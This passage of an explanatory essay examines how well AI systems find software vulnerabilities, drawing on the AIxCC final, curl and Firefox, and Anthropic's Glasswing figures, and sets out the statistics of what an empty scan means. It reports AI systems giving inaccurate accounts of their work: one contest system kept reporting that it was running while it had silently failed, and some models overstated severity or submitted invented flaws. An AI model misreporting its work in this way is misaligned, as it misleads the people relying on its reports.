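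Five teams gave their models' failed attempts to the fuzzers, hoping that a nearly correct input would need only a small random change. Three teams also gave their models information from the fuzzers, so that a model could start from what the fuzzers had already reached.

### What every team missed

Seven of the 63 flaws were found by neither the plain fuzzer nor any contestant. Two of these were in curl, behind cryptographic transformations. To reach one, an input had to pass through a series of bit operations. To reach the other, it had to be encrypted with the AES cipher and also encoded. Decompression had not stopped the systems, but these transformations had more steps, and Zhang and colleagues think the models' small errors added up. They suggest giving the models tools to check each step.

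The other five were in PDFBox, a Java library for reading PDF files, and shared one harness. The harness exposed six planted flaws, of which four made the program hang and two exhausted its memory. A fuzzer that found the easiest flaw kept triggering it, and the program hung each time before reaching the deeper ones. Hangs also leave almost identical traces, so systems that tried to discard duplicates treated different flaws as one. Human testers would probably patch the shallow flaw temporarily and carry on, but no team's system tried this.

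If the contestants found 54 flaws and only 22 of those were beyond the fuzzer, they must have missed two that plain fuzzing could find. Individual systems missed many more of these. The reasons Zhang and colleagues give are mostly mundane:

- Building Wireshark with all its harnesses took about a terabyte of disk space, which probably crashed some systems.
- A flaw in systemd, which starts and manages services on Linux, caused a crash only the second time the program ran. The organizers ran each input 100 times, but some systems ran theirs once and threw away correct answers.
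- A flaw in the video decoder dav1d was an overflow of a signed integer, the kind of error that broke binary search. The most common sanitizer does not look for it. Several teams had included one that does, but only Trail of Bits handled the flaw correctly.
- In shadowsocks-libev, a tool for getting around internet censorship, five similar flaws sat on different lines of one function, and some systems merged them into one.

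Team Atlanta's system failed too, on all the challenges for Apache POI. This Java library for Office documents had seven planted flaws. The system kept reporting that it was running and gave no other sign that it had failed, so someone waiting for results could not have told the failure from a search that had found nothing.

### Judging whether an alert is real

The alert-judging task was the only part of the final where a system could earn points for concluding that a suspected flaw did not exist. The organizers sent out 13 alerts, eight real and five false.

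Team Atlanta, Trail of Bits and Fuzzing Brain relied mainly on triggering inputs. Their systems declared an alert valid if one of their inputs caused a crash at the place the alert described. If no input matched, they gave no verdict, because a failed search could not show that the alert was false. Trail of Bits and Fuzzing Brain made no mistakes when they had a triggering input, but Trail of Bits gave only one verdict. Team Atlanta got two of its eight verdicts wrong because it matched inputs to false alerts. Those inputs caused crashes, but not because of the flaws the alerts described.

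42-b3yond-6ug and Shellphish asked a language model to judge each alert valid or invalid. 42-b3yond-6ug was right on 10 of the 13 alerts and Shellphish on 9. Both did only slightly better than declaring every alert valid, which would have got 8 right, and 13 alerts are too few to say much about the models' judgment. Theori compared each alert with its own list of suspected flaws. It at first rejected alerts that matched nothing on the list, then changed its verdict if it later found evidence for an alert it had rejected.

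The organizers awarded few points for this task, at most 1 per alert, so the teams had less reason to work on it than on repairs. The task is also hard because properly rejecting an alert takes an argument that covers every possible input, and none of the teams' strategies required one.

### How realistic the test was

Stenberg (2025), curl's lead developer, looked up the flaws that the organizers had put into his project and described them in *AIxCC curl details*. They had added support for three invented protocols, one of them called "totallyfineprotocl", each with a crude memory error. Another flaw copied part of a web server's reply into a 64-byte buffer without checking its length. Stenberg thought the flaws "rather straight forward" and suspected that many current tools could find them, though he had not looked closely at the other projects. Someone told him that the general idea had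 been to put back flaws from old CVEs, and he did not know why the organizers had not done this for curl.

Old flaws would have been more natural, but the organizers feared that a model might remember them from its training. Writing new ones avoids that problem, but a flaw invented for a contest may be easier to notice than one a programmer makes by accident. In some cases the planted code was a backdoor marked with the word "flag", as in hacking competitions.

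More than half of the C flaws were in Wireshark, systemd and shadowsocks-libev. The organizers' notes suggest that they meant these flaws mainly to test repair and the sorting of duplicates, and most were easy to find. The overall recall figure is therefore higher than it would be for a set of flaws chosen to be hard to find.

In another way the contest was harder than it looks, because systems had to produce an input that reached the flaw, even when a person reading the faulty line might see the error at once. Two of the six flaws that Stenberg described lie behind cryptographic transformations, and no team found them. A system could have recognized these two flaws and still received no credit for finding them. Theori's system produced three correct repairs without triggering inputs, so it did recognize some flaws without triggering them. The 86 percent may therefore understate how many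 flaws the systems noticed.

The harnesses helped the AI systems a lot, because somebody had already decided which parts of each program to test and written the code that connects those parts to a fuzzer. Developers often lack this help. GStreamer's weak point was that its harnesses left most of the code untested. The final did not measure whether an AI system could notice and fill that kind of gap. Zhang and colleagues list writing harnesses and coping with unfamiliar build systems as tasks for a future contest.

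The contest also defined failure in advance, mainly as a crash or an error that a sanitizer could detect. The 63 flaws covered 34 categories and went beyond memory errors to include, for example, command injection, in which an attacker gets a program to run the attacker's commands. But a program that returned a wrong answer without crashing or triggering a sanitizer would usually have passed. The recall figure applies to planted flaws of detectable kinds, in code that a supplied harness could reach. The final produced no such figure for real flaws in code without harnesses.

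### From the contest to real projects

After the final, DARPA and ARPA-H offered another $1.4 million to finalists who used their systems on important real software. The teams first had to adapt the systems, which were built to find planted flaws and to write reports for automated scoring instead of for people. Cybersecurity Dive reports that by the time the program ended in March 2026, the teams had found 83 vulnerabilities in more than 30 projects, including Android, Linux, SQLite and the database Redis. The agencies paid out $830,000.

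All seven systems are open source, but Chin, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *OSS-CRS*, found them largely unusable outside their original teams, because each depended on cloud infrastructure that the organizers had since shut down. The researchers built a replacement that runs on ordinary machines and moved Team Atlanta's system to it. The system then found 10 previously unknown bugs, three of them high-severity, in eight projects. Google's fuzzers had already been testing all eight through OSS-Fuzz.

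Theori has turned its system into a commercial product, Xint, which has found flaws in the Postgres database and in the core of Apple's operating systems. DARPA has since hired the company again to study messaging applications used in military communications, according to Business Wire's *DARPA Selects Xint.io to Research Source Code Vulnerabilities in Critical Messaging Applications* (2026). Trail of Bits has built a new system to search the software inside medical devices, often without access to source code.

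By late 2026 the AI companies' own systems were working on a much larger scale. OpenAI's *A thousand fewer paths to root*, published in November, describes a single run that validated 948 flaws in the Linux kernel and generated patches for them. Each flaw could let someone with limited access to a computer gain greater control of it. The run cost $1.2 million, or nearly $1,300 per flaw. It found far more flaws than all the AIxCC finalists together, but nobody had planted them, so the count doesn't show the run's recall, meaning the share of existing flaws it found.

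## When an AI report is right: crashes, specifications and maintainers' judgement

A figure such as OpenAI's 948 Linux flaws is only as reliable as the method used to decide which reports to count. Programmers call such a method a test oracle. It determines whether an observed behavior is wrong, and it can be a crash, a written specification or a person's judgment. Some of these are much more reliable than others, so whether people can trust AI's reports (premise 2) depends on the kind of flaw and on how much each report claims.

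### What decides that a program has gone wrong

Memory errors are the easiest flaws to confirm. A sanitizer such as AddressSanitizer, which Mozilla relies on, can detect them without information about the program's purpose, because no correct program reads memory it has already freed. About two-thirds of the CVE records on Anthropic's public dashboard of AI-found flaws concern memory errors of this sort (Anthropic, 2026).

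Logic errors, where the program runs as written but the code is wrong, cause no such failure. The dashboard lists several in wolfSSL, a widely used cryptography library. One function accepted a digital signature of two zeros, so anyone could forge a signature. Another decrypted messages without checking the tag that reveals tampering. A sanitizer would detect neither, because the library used its memory correctly. They are errors because the definitions of these cryptographic schemes require software to reject forgeries. With such a rule, a tester can demonstrate the flaw almost as easily as a crash, by forging a signature and showing that the library accepts it.

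Most code doesn't implement a published standard, and its documentation can be wrong. In 2025 an AI tool called ZeroPath examined a function in curl that looks up internet addresses. A comment above the function implied that callers could leave out one of its arguments, but the code always wrote to that argument and would crash if it was missing. The tool reported the mismatch, and curl's developers decided the code was fine and corrected the comment. Stenberg warns that outdated comments can also lead these tools to report errors that don't exist.

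Deciding whether a bug is a vulnerability can be even harder. Firefox displays websites in restricted processes, called sandboxes, and keeps its more powerful functions in a separate parent process. An AI reported that an attacker who had taken over a restricted process could make the parent process decode any image as desktop wallpaper. Nothing crashed, and the attacker would also have needed a flaw in the image decoder to do harm, which was only hypothetical. Mozilla fixed the problem anyway. It notes that the report required reasoning about which inputs the parent process should trust, which is difficult to automate.

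### The four claims in a report

A vulnerability report usually claims that the program behaves as described, that this behavior is a bug, that the bug is a vulnerability, and that the vulnerability has a certain severity. A report can be right about the bug but wrong about whether it is a vulnerability or how severe it is, so a tool's precision depends on which claim one checks.

*Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (Stenberg, 2026) describes a scan of curl's source code in May 2026. Someone outside the curl team ran Claude Mythos Preview on the code and sent Stenberg the report, which listed five "confirmed security vulnerabilities." The AI had done the confirming itself. After several hours of review, Stenberg's team concluded that three were false positives, because curl's documentation already described the behavior. Of the other two, one was an ordinary bug and one was a low-severity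 vulnerability. The report's precision was therefore 20 percent for vulnerabilities and 40 percent for bugs of any kind.

The rest of the report was more accurate. It described about twenty bugs, and Stenberg saw barely any false positives. According to its notes on method, the model found the bugs by reading the code and checked each one by rereading the relevant parts. Mozilla's early experiments with reading alone had produced too many false alarms to be practical, so this result suggests that the models themselves have improved. The model's mistakes were concentrated in its most serious claims, which depended on what curl guarantees its users.

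Even when nobody doubts that a flaw is real, judging its severity is a separate problem. In September 2026 Luna Tong of Anthropic reported that curl could use memory it had already freed while uploading a file, which in principle let a malicious server run its own code on the user's computer. She had found the flaw with OSS Scanner, which Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) describes as a free scanning service for projects that sign up. Her report included a complete environment for reproducing the attack, and curl's security team confirmed the flaw within hours.

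The team then had to judge how likely a real attack was to succeed. The victim would have to upload a file of roughly 135 kilobytes to the attacker's server. The attacker would need to know what kind of processor the victim had, and curl would have to allocate memory in a particular order, but that order varies between versions of Linux and the libraries involved. There was room for only about 23 bytes of the attacker's code. Stenberg and his colleagues concluded that most attempts would just crash the program, so they rated the flaw "high" instead of "critical." The demonstration had proved that the attack could work, but not how often these conditions would occur together.

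### Firefox: testing a suspicion before reporting it

Some of the best evidence that AI reports can be accurate comes from Firefox. In early 2026 Anthropic's researchers used Claude Opus 4.6 to search the browser's JavaScript engine for flaws, then worked with Mozilla to search the rest of the code. Mozilla's *Hardening Firefox with Anthropic's Red Team* reports that the search led to 22 CVEs, 14 of them for high-severity flaws, and uncovered 90 other bugs. Mozilla had fixed all 22 vulnerabilities by Firefox 148.

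Each of Anthropic's initial reports included a short input that triggered the flaw, so Mozilla's engineers could confirm the flaws quickly and began fixing them within hours. Some of the less serious findings were failures of the program's internal checks, which fuzzers also tend to find. But the model also found kinds of logic errors that fuzzers had missed.

Mozilla then built its own system on the computers and software it already used for fuzzing. The system starts many temporary virtual machines, each with an agent assigned to a particular file. Mozilla prompts each agent, in essence, to assume that this part of the code contains a bug, find it and build a test case. In many files that assumption will be false, or at least unknown, and a model that could only read the code might make up a plausible bug. Mozilla's agents have to test suspected bugs before reporting them and can drop those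 that fail the test. The system also compares the remaining reports with known bugs so that engineers do not examine the same flaw twice.

To look for ways out of Firefox's sandbox, an agent may assume that an attacker already controls the restricted process and rewrite the Firefox code that runs there. It may not change the parent process's code, because a real attacker in that position could not. A crash in these tests is good evidence only if the agent has followed this rule.

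Mozilla later switched its agents to Claude Mythos Preview, and Firefox 150 fixed 271 flaws that the model had found. Mozilla rated 180 of them high severity, 80 moderate and 11 low. In April 2026 it released 423 security fixes, compared with 20 to 30 in a typical month of 2025. Besides the 271 flaws, these fixes covered 41 bugs that outsiders had reported and 111 that Mozilla had found in other ways or fixed in other releases. Mozilla found roughly a third of the 111 with conventional methods such as fuzzing.

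CVE counts give a very different impression from bug counts because Mozilla groups internally found bugs under shared CVEs. Those for Firefox 150 fall under three CVEs, covering 154, 55 and 107 bugs. The total of 316 is higher than Mythos Preview's 271 because it includes bugs that Mozilla found with other models and methods. The flaws that Anthropic reported for Firefox 148 got individual CVEs because they came from outside Mozilla. Opus 4.6's findings therefore account for 22 CVEs, and Mythos Preview's for at most three.

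Mozilla's posts give the number of bugs that engineers accepted and fixed, but not the number of reports they rejected, so they do not show what share of the reports were right. Mozilla also bases severity largely on the type of crash, so it did not need a demonstrated attack to rate each of the 180 flaws as high-severity. Mozilla says that a single such flaw is usually not enough to compromise Firefox, since an attacker would still have to get past its other defenses.

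### Anthropic's accuracy figures

Project Glasswing, Anthropic's program to find flaws in important software, provides the missing total needed to calculate how often AI reports are right. Anthropic gave about 50 partners access to Mythos Preview and also used the model to scan open-source projects. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update from May, says the model had reported 23,019 vulnerabilities in more than 1,000 open-source projects and rated 6,202 of them high or critical. Six outside security firms, and in a few cases Anthropic, had assessed 1,752 of those 6,202 by reproducing the problem and rating its severity again.

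They found that 1,587 of the 1,752 (90.6 percent) were real and that 1,094 (62.4 percent) were of high or critical severity. The other 493 real flaws were less serious than the model had rated them. Anthropic projected from this that the full set of 6,202 would contain nearly 3,900 high- or critical-severity flaws. That estimate is fair only if the 1,752 were typical of the full set, and Anthropic does not explain in the update how it chose them.

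One of the partners, the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare, found 2,000 bugs in its own systems and considered the model's false positive rate better than that of human testers, though Anthropic does not give the rate.

By November 2, 2026, the total had grown to 37,966 candidates from all Claude models. The outside firms had reviewed 6,376 of them and judged 6,009, or 94.2 percent, to be real. This rate is not directly comparable with May's 90.6 percent, because it covers findings of every severity and the May figure covered only those the model had rated high or critical.

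The 94.2 percent true positive rate is also based on a generous definition of success. According to Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026), it includes duplicates and "won't fix" findings. "Won't fix" findings are real bugs that a project's maintainers will probably leave alone, for example because the project doesn't try to defend against that kind of attack. The rate is therefore closer to the share of findings that are real bugs than to the share that are vulnerabilities. Anthropic acknowledges that the firms can be wrong, and says the number of patches is a more reliable but slower measure of impact.

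The figure also doesn't apply to most of the reports maintainers receive. Of the 5,087 reports Anthropic had sent by November, 3,225 had gone to maintainers without outside review, in some cases because the maintainers asked for this. According to the dashboard, these unreviewed reports may contain false positives.

Claude's severity ratings agree with the firms' more often than they did in May, but the newer comparison covers a selected group of findings in which better agreement would be expected. The dashboard compares ratings for 1,868 findings, and they match exactly in 88 percent of cases. Claude rated 1,430 of these findings high or critical, and the firms put 96 percent of them in the same two categories, compared with 62.4 percent in May. The newer comparison includes only findings in Anthropic's public ledger, which lists flaws the company has reported or plans to report. Most false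 reports drop out before that stage, and Anthropic gives priority to serious flaws. Even in this selected group, the firms agreed with only 170 of Claude's 302 "critical" ratings.

### What the critics found

Outsiders have tried to check these numbers. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, examined the ledger in September for his employer, VulnCheck. The company sells data that helps customers decide which vulnerabilities to fix first, so it benefits from doubts about raw counts of flaws. (Anthropic, of course, benefits from confidence in its models.)

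Garrity questioned the true positive rate, which Anthropic then put at 91.4 percent, because Anthropic had withdrawn 245 of the 2,736 findings in the ledger and listed only 202 as fixed. His argument is weak, because the number of fixes depends mostly on how quickly maintainers can work, and a withdrawn finding is not necessarily false. Anthropic withdraws an entry if someone had already reported the flaw, or if it edits the details and creates a new entry. Even if all 245 had been false, they would have made up 9 percent of the ledger, which is about what a true positive rate of 91 percent implies.

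In November, VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) raised a similar objection to the newer figures. Withdrawn findings had risen to 419, and duplicates had jumped from two to more than 1,600. VulnCheck took the duplicates as a sign that other people were finding the flaws while Anthropic delayed disclosing them. But Anthropic defines a ledger duplicate as a flaw that matches another of its own findings. *Glasswing* (2026), from the German news site KIberblick, compared the two accounts and concluded that some of VulnCheck's criticism holds up and some rests on a misreading. Duplicates still make up more than a fifth of the ledger, so the 37,966 candidates probably correspond to considerably fewer distinct flaws.

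Garrity's comparison of severity ratings is harder to dismiss. Among findings that both Claude and a project's maintainers had rated, Claude rated 91.5 percent as high or critical, while the maintainers rated 51.3 percent that way. These findings are also a selected group, because maintainers usually rate a finding only when they publish a security advisory. But they rarely publish advisories for bugs they consider ordinary, so including every finding might well widen the gap.

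Anthropic's explanation is that many projects have their own severity rules, which Claude does not have when it rates a flaw. Under its policy, *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure*, Anthropic generally accepts the maintainers' rating when they disagree with its own. Garrity suspects that the model makes a generic judgment and would do better with instructions from an expert in rating severity. If either explanation is right, better prompts would remove part of the error.

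In June, the security expert Bruce Schneier made a broader complaint in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (Schneier, 2026). He wrote that there was "something fishy about the data" and objected that Anthropic would not release details and was asking people to trust it. Anthropic has a reason for secrecy, because publishing an unrepaired flaw would help attackers. It partly addresses the complaint with the ledger, where it publishes a hash for each finding, a short string computed from the full report. Any change to the report would produce a different hash, so once Anthropic releases the report, anyone can check that nothing in it has been altered, including the severity that Claude originally assigned. Until then, outsiders can't tell whether the finding is real.

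By early November the dashboard showed details of about 95 of the 230 CVEs assigned to its findings, so most of the findings behind the 94.2 percent remain hidden. The dashboard also covers only open-source software, as KIberblick points out. Glasswing's partners had found more than ten thousand high- or critical-severity flaws by May, according to Anthropic. Schneier's objection still applies to the flaws that companies such as Microsoft and Cisco find and quietly fix in their own products, because these never appear on the dashboard.

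### curl: from invented flaws to real bugs

The maintainers of curl can judge AI reports independently because they have no stake in the tools that produce them. Stenberg recalls that before AI reports became common, somewhat more than 15 percent of the security reports sent to curl turned out to be vulnerabilities. In 2025 the share fell below 5 percent.

People were sending curl long, confident reports of flaws that language models had made up, and its maintainers had to spend time disproving each one. In May 2025 Stenberg announced that curl would immediately ban anyone who submitted such reports. In the same statement, which the programmer Simon Willison reproduced on his blog, Stenberg said the project had still not seen one valid security report made with AI help.

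The first came from Google's Big Sleep team that August. In September a researcher named Joshua Rogers sent curl a list of more than 200 possible problems, most of which he had apparently found with ZeroPath. The list led to about 50 bug fixes. Some of the other items were false positives, but many were small issues that the maintainers didn't consider worth changing or didn't quite agree with.

Meanwhile, curl kept receiving invented reports. At the end of January 2026 it closed its bug bounty, which paid people for reporting vulnerabilities. Stenberg said the program had paid more than $100,000 for 87 confirmed vulnerabilities since 2019. He hoped that ending the payments would discourage people from sending in junk.

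The reports had improved by April 2026, when Stenberg wrote that 15 to 16 percent of them were confirmed vulnerabilities, as in the years before AI, and that many more of the others described real bugs. By autumn he was saying that invented reports had been "practically gone" since spring. All of the hundreds of reports that curl had received in recent months involved AI to some extent. Many included a working demonstration, which used to be difficult for researchers to produce and now takes a prompt or two.

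Ending the bounty may have driven away some careless reporters, so better models may not explain all of the improvement. Still, curl received more reports than ever after the bounty closed, and maintainers of many other projects told Stenberg they were seeing the same change.

Most of these reports are still overstated. In its November article, VulnCheck counted 34 published reports to curl from Anthropic's OSS Scanner. The maintainers had confirmed six as low-severity vulnerabilities, decided that 19 were not vulnerabilities, and had yet to decide on the other nine.

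Curl's maintainers had judged 25 of the reports and accepted six, or 24 percent, as vulnerabilities. VulnCheck took this as a reason to doubt Anthropic's 94.2 percent, but the two figures measure different things. The outside firms count a real bug as a success even if its maintainers will probably never fix it, while the 24 percent includes only what curl's maintainers accept as a vulnerability. Some of the 19 rejected reports may still describe real bugs, since curl treats a rejected claim as "just a bug."

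The 24 percent also depends on what curl counts as a vulnerability, and that standard has changed. Stenberg has said that he aims to reject more reports of flaws that don't hurt any users or existing applications. He complains that AI models try endless combinations of curl's options until something unexpected happens, even if no real program would use that combination. Some of the 19 rejected reports might have counted as low-severity vulnerabilities a year earlier.

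Even under fixed rules, it can be hard to decide whether a bug is a vulnerability. Stenberg wrote in his weekly email that one Friday in April he confirmed a vulnerability, then changed his mind and called it "just a bug." Since late October, curl has handled claims of low and medium severity in public, where anyone can argue for a different verdict. The project also can't simply refuse to recognize minor vulnerabilities, because the CVE Program has an appeals process and someone else could assign a CVE if curl declined to.

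Before AI, about 85 percent of the reports that curl received were not vulnerabilities, and Stenberg says that human reporters also struggle to tell a vulnerability from a bug or to judge its severity. AI-assisted reporters now recognize vulnerabilities about as well as people did without AI, and they are considerably better at finding something that is at least a bug.

### How far premise 2 holds

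When a report includes an input that triggers an error and a sanitizer detects that error, maintainers can check the report themselves. Premise 2 therefore holds for these flaws even if maintainers don't much trust the AI.

An AI's claim that something is a bug now also deserves a good deal of trust, at least for strong models and well-known open-source projects. In Project Glasswing, the outside firms found that more than nine in ten such claims were right. That is accurate enough to justify investigating every report, but not changing the code without investigating, since the error may be in the documentation.

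People still have to decide whether a bug is a vulnerability and how severe it is. Both judgments depend on facts that the code may not contain, such as how people use the program and which attacks its developers have promised to resist. Projects could write down more of this for AI tools to read. But they settle some of these questions only when a report forces them to, as curl's changing standards show, so a model can't always look up the answer.

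Mozilla attributes its improved results to more capable models and to better systems for directing them and filtering out their mistakes. These systems work best where a test can expose a wrong guess. They help much less with a missing permission check or a wrong calculation, unless somebody has stated what the program should do.

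## What it means when an AI scanner finds nothing

An AI can be right in nearly every report it makes and still miss most of the flaws in a program. Premise 3 holds that when a capable scanner finds nothing, there is probably little to find. This had an unplanned test in 2026, when several AI systems searched the curl project's code one after another. Curl published the vulnerabilities they found, so anyone can compare one scanner's empty result with what others later found in the same code.

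### curl's record in 2026

Mythos Preview's scan of curl in May covered about 178,000 lines of code and led to the discovery of one low-severity vulnerability. According to the method notes that Stenberg reproduced, the scan examined areas including all three versions of HTTP, connection reuse and the checks on a server's identity, and found no memory-safety flaws. Stenberg expected more problems to be found, and hoped that Mythos and other AIs would keep scanning curl "until they truly stop finding new problems."

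By late May curl had twelve confirmed vulnerabilities waiting for its next release, as Stenberg wrote in *curl up 2026 summary* (2026). By June 12 it had eighteen, according to his weekly email. One of them came from an engineer at Trail of Bits who spent a week on curl's code, presumably with OpenAI's models, and listed 22 issues. On June 24 Stenberg published all eighteen, a record for a single release. Four were medium severity and the rest were low. AISLE (2026), a company that sells AI-based code audits, found six of the eighteen, including three memory errors.

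The maintainers were exhausted by then and accepted no vulnerability reports in July. On August 24, with three vulnerabilities waiting for the next release, Stenberg wrote that Mythos "can't find any more" and that OpenAI's Codex Security showed an empty list. In May he had hoped for this, and it seemed to have happened.

OpenAI and Anthropic's finding of no vulnerabilities in curl held for less than a day. According to *AISLE Discovered Six curl CVEs After OpenAI and Anthropic Found Zero* (Fort, 2026), AISLE then sent curl 29 reports. Curl's security team accepted six of them as low-severity vulnerabilities within days. AISLE had reported three of the six on August 24 itself.

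The high-severity flaw that Luna Tong found with Anthropic's OSS Scanner (CVE-2026-92392) came on September 15. Curl had published only two others of that severity since 2021, according to *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities* (Stenberg, 2026). *A UAF turned RCE* (Stenberg, 2026) and the original report explain how it works. A program starts to upload a file over HTTP/2. The server makes curl pause, sends part of a reply, and cancels the transfer but leaves the connection open. Curl ends the transfer but mistakenly keeps a pointer to the transfer's record. The program then frees that record, as it should. When the program later shuts down the structure that manages all its transfers, curl follows the old pointer into memory that may now hold data from the server. The flaw appears only when these events happen in this order, so it is easy to miss when reading any one piece of the code.

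The October release fixed this flaw and at least 21 others. In November, Stenberg wrote in *curl on OSS-Scanner* and other posts that 81 vulnerabilities had been confirmed in 2026. About 30 of these were published after August 24, not counting the three that were already waiting on that date.

### Whether new code explains the later finds

Curl's developers made 525 changes in the ten weeks before the September release, so the code could have been clean when a scanner checked it in August, even if other people found flaws in September. To rule this out, one has to check when each flaw entered the code.

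Curl and Debian, a widely used version of Linux, publish this information on tracker pages such as Debian's *CVE-2026-80230*. The table shows the origins of the six flaws AISLE reported in August.

| Flaw | Entered the code | Record |
|---|---|---|
| A way around a check on the server's key (CVE-2026-80230) | October 2015 | Debian |
| A cookie that applies to too many sites (CVE-2026-82209) | December 2015 | curl |
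| Wrong reuse of a connection, on Windows and macOS (CVE-2026-80231) | June 2020 | Debian |
| Use of freed memory with the OpenSSL library (CVE-2026-80229) | Between February 2023 and June 2025 | Debian |
| Stored certificates that override a program's own check (CVE-2026-82208) | Between February 2023 and June 2025 | Debian |
| A way around a cookie's "secure" setting (CVE-2026-80255) | April 2025 | Debian |

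All six vulnerabilities had been in curl for more than a year when Mythos and Codex Security scanned it and found nothing. The same is true of at least eight vulnerabilities from the October release, which the curl project dates to versions released between November 2003 and March 2024. These fourteen vulnerabilities therefore did not come from code added after the scans.

The high-severity flaw is not in curl's list of flaws affecting version 8.8.0, released in May 2024, so it must have entered the code after that version. It may have done so before or after Mythos's scan in May 2026, so we can't count it as a flaw the scan missed.

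The dates also allow a rough estimate of the May scan's recall. Besides the fourteen flaws, the scanned code contained at least two others that curl published in June. Curl dates one to a version from January 2022, and AISLE traced the other to March 2001. The scan therefore found one of at least 16 vulnerabilities, a recall of no more than about 6 percent, and this figure will fall if anyone finds more old flaws. But it describes one scan with one set of instructions, and a longer search with the same model might have done much better.

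AISLE presents August as a contest that it won six to zero, and it has an obvious interest in doing so. The comparison is uneven because curl had already fixed what Mythos found, leaving only flaws that Mythos had missed. AISLE had also searched curl before, but it improved its product in late summer, and nobody has published how much computing each system used. Greg Kroah-Hartman, who maintains the stable releases of Linux, did tell Stenberg that he was seeing the same pattern in Linux.

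Two capable scanners found nothing in curl, even though it contained six flaws that curl's own team accepted. This counts against premise 3 whichever system is better.

### Running the same scanner again

Language models give different answers to the same prompt, so a scanner may miss a flaw in one run and find it in the next. In 2025 the security researcher Sean Heelan measured this in *How I used o3 to find CVE-2025-37899*. He had already found a use-after-free flaw by hand in ksmbd, the part of the Linux kernel that shares files over a network. He gave OpenAI's model o3 about 3,300 lines of the relevant code and asked it 100 times to look for flaws of this type. It found the flaw in 8 runs and concluded in 66 that there was no flaw.

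If each run has an 8 percent chance of finding a flaw, the chance that 25 independent runs all miss it is 0.92<sup>25</sup>, or about 12 percent. It takes 36 runs to bring this below 5 percent. Heelan then gave o3 about 12,000 lines of code, which is closer to how people would use such a tool, and it found the same flaw in only 1 run out of 100. At that rate, 25 runs would all miss it 78 percent of the time, and it would take 299 runs to bring this below 5 percent. In the output of the other runs, Heelan noticed a report of a similar, previously unknown flaw.

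O3 is now an old model, and current models would probably find Heelan's flaw far more often. The same arithmetic still applies to flaws they rarely find.

It also assumes that every flaw is equally likely to be found, which makes repetition look more effective than it is. Suppose that half of a program's flaws each have a 16 percent chance of being found in any run, and the other half are never found. The average is still 8 percent, but after 25 runs about 51 percent of the flaws remain instead of 12 percent. The scanner will have found nearly all the flaws it can, so further runs will turn up almost nothing new and the search will look finished.

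Models seem nearly unable to find some flaws until someone changes the task. In June 2026 Category Labs gave Claude Opus 4.8 an early design document for its blockchain. One safety check in the design covered only the balance of a transaction's sender, when it should have covered every account that the transaction changed. The model missed this bug, which the company considers simple, but found a subtler one in the same document. An earlier model, Opus 4.6, missed another of the company's bugs in an ordinary review but found it when asked to attempt a formal proof. Repeating the ordinary review might never have found that bug.

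This also limits what very large searches can show. In Anthropic's thousand runs on OpenBSD, each agent worked on one file, so agents examined any particular file far fewer than a thousand times.

### How many flaws a good scan leaves behind

Suppose that programs like the one being scanned have about 20 flaws on average, and that a scanner finds each flaw independently with probability 0.9. That 90 percent recall would be excellent, but the scanner would still miss an average of 2 flaws per program. If the number of flaws per program follows a Poisson distribution, as counts of rare, independent events usually do, the chance that the scanner misses none is e<sup>−2</sup>, or about 13.5 percent. It would therefore miss at least one flaw in about six programs out of seven.

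To be 95 percent sure that no flaws remain, the expected number remaining must be about 0.05, because e<sup>−0.05</sup> is about 0.95. If the code started with 20 flaws, the scanner would need a recall of about 99.7 percent. The best single system in the AI Cyber Challenge had a recall of at most 68 percent on planted flaws, which would leave more than six of the 20.

The number of flaws expected before the scan matters as much as the scanner's recall. If similar programs average one flaw per ten programs, because they are short or because people have already checked them thoroughly, the same scanner with 90 percent recall leaves an expected 0.01 flaws per program. An empty result would then be very reassuring, but mostly because of what people knew before the scan.

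In this model, the expected number of remaining flaws is 2 whether the scanner found 18 or none, because the model takes the expected total of 20 flaws and the 90 percent detection rate as known. If both figures were right, the scanner would find nothing in only about one in 66 million programs. Anyone who saw that happen should conclude that either the program had far fewer than 20 flaws or the scanner was finding far fewer than 90 percent of them.

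### Clean code or a blind scanner

An empty result doesn't show whether the program has no flaws or the scanner can't detect them. Suppose a program is equally likely to have 20 flaws or none, and there is a 5 percent chance that the scanner can't detect flaws in this kind of program. If the scanner finds nothing, the chance that the program has 20 flaws falls from 50 percent to just under 5 percent. If the chance that the scanner can't detect them is 50 percent instead, it falls only to 33 percent. Running the same scanner again doesn't help in either case, because a scanner that can't detect the flaws will find nothing every time.

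Planting known flaws in a program can help show how much a scanner misses. In the early 1970s Harlan Mills of IBM proposed adding artificial errors to a program and then testing it as usual. If a team plants 20 errors and the testers find 15 of them, they are presumably finding about 75 percent of the real errors too. If they have also found 6 real errors, there were probably about 8 in total, so about 2 remain. Planted errors are even more useful when the testers find no real ones, because they show whether the testers could have found any.

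Planted flaws also reveal when a scanner has broken down. Planting one easy flaw in each project and checking every few hours whether the scanner had found it would have exposed Team Atlanta's silent failure on Apache POI.

A strong claim about a scanner's recall requires many planted flaws. A scanner that finds 10 out of 10 could still have a true recall as low as 74 percent, because a scanner with that recall would get a perfect score one time in 20. Even a perfect score on all 63 flaws in the AI Cyber Challenge would have supported a claim of only about 95 percent recall. To support a claim of 99.7 percent, a scanner would have to find about a thousand planted flaws without missing any.

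The planted flaws also have to be as hard to find as real ones, and those in the AI Cyber Challenge may not have been. A scanner that finds obvious flaws may still miss a mistake that depends on the order in which a server and a program do things. Curl's 81 vulnerabilities from 2026 would make a more realistic test. A tester could give a new scanner the code as it stood in January and count how many it finds. But the advisories are public, so this would work only for models trained before curl published them and run without internet access.

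### Estimating the flaws that nobody has found

Category Labs says a programmer known as zooko suggested thinking about AI bug-finding the way biologists count frogs in a pond. The biologists catch some frogs, mark them and let them go, and later catch some more. If 40 percent of the second catch have marks, the first catch was probably about 40 percent of all the frogs.

Suppose one scanner finds 40 flaws in a program and another finds 30, with 12 in common. The first scanner found 12 of the second one's 30, or 40 percent. If it also found 40 percent of all the flaws, the program has 100. Together the scanners found 58 different flaws, so both missed the other 42. This method, called capture-recapture, estimates the total by multiplying the two counts and dividing by the overlap (40 × 30 / 12 = 100).

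The result is sensitive to the overlap. With 9 flaws in common the estimate would be 133, and with 15 it would be 80.

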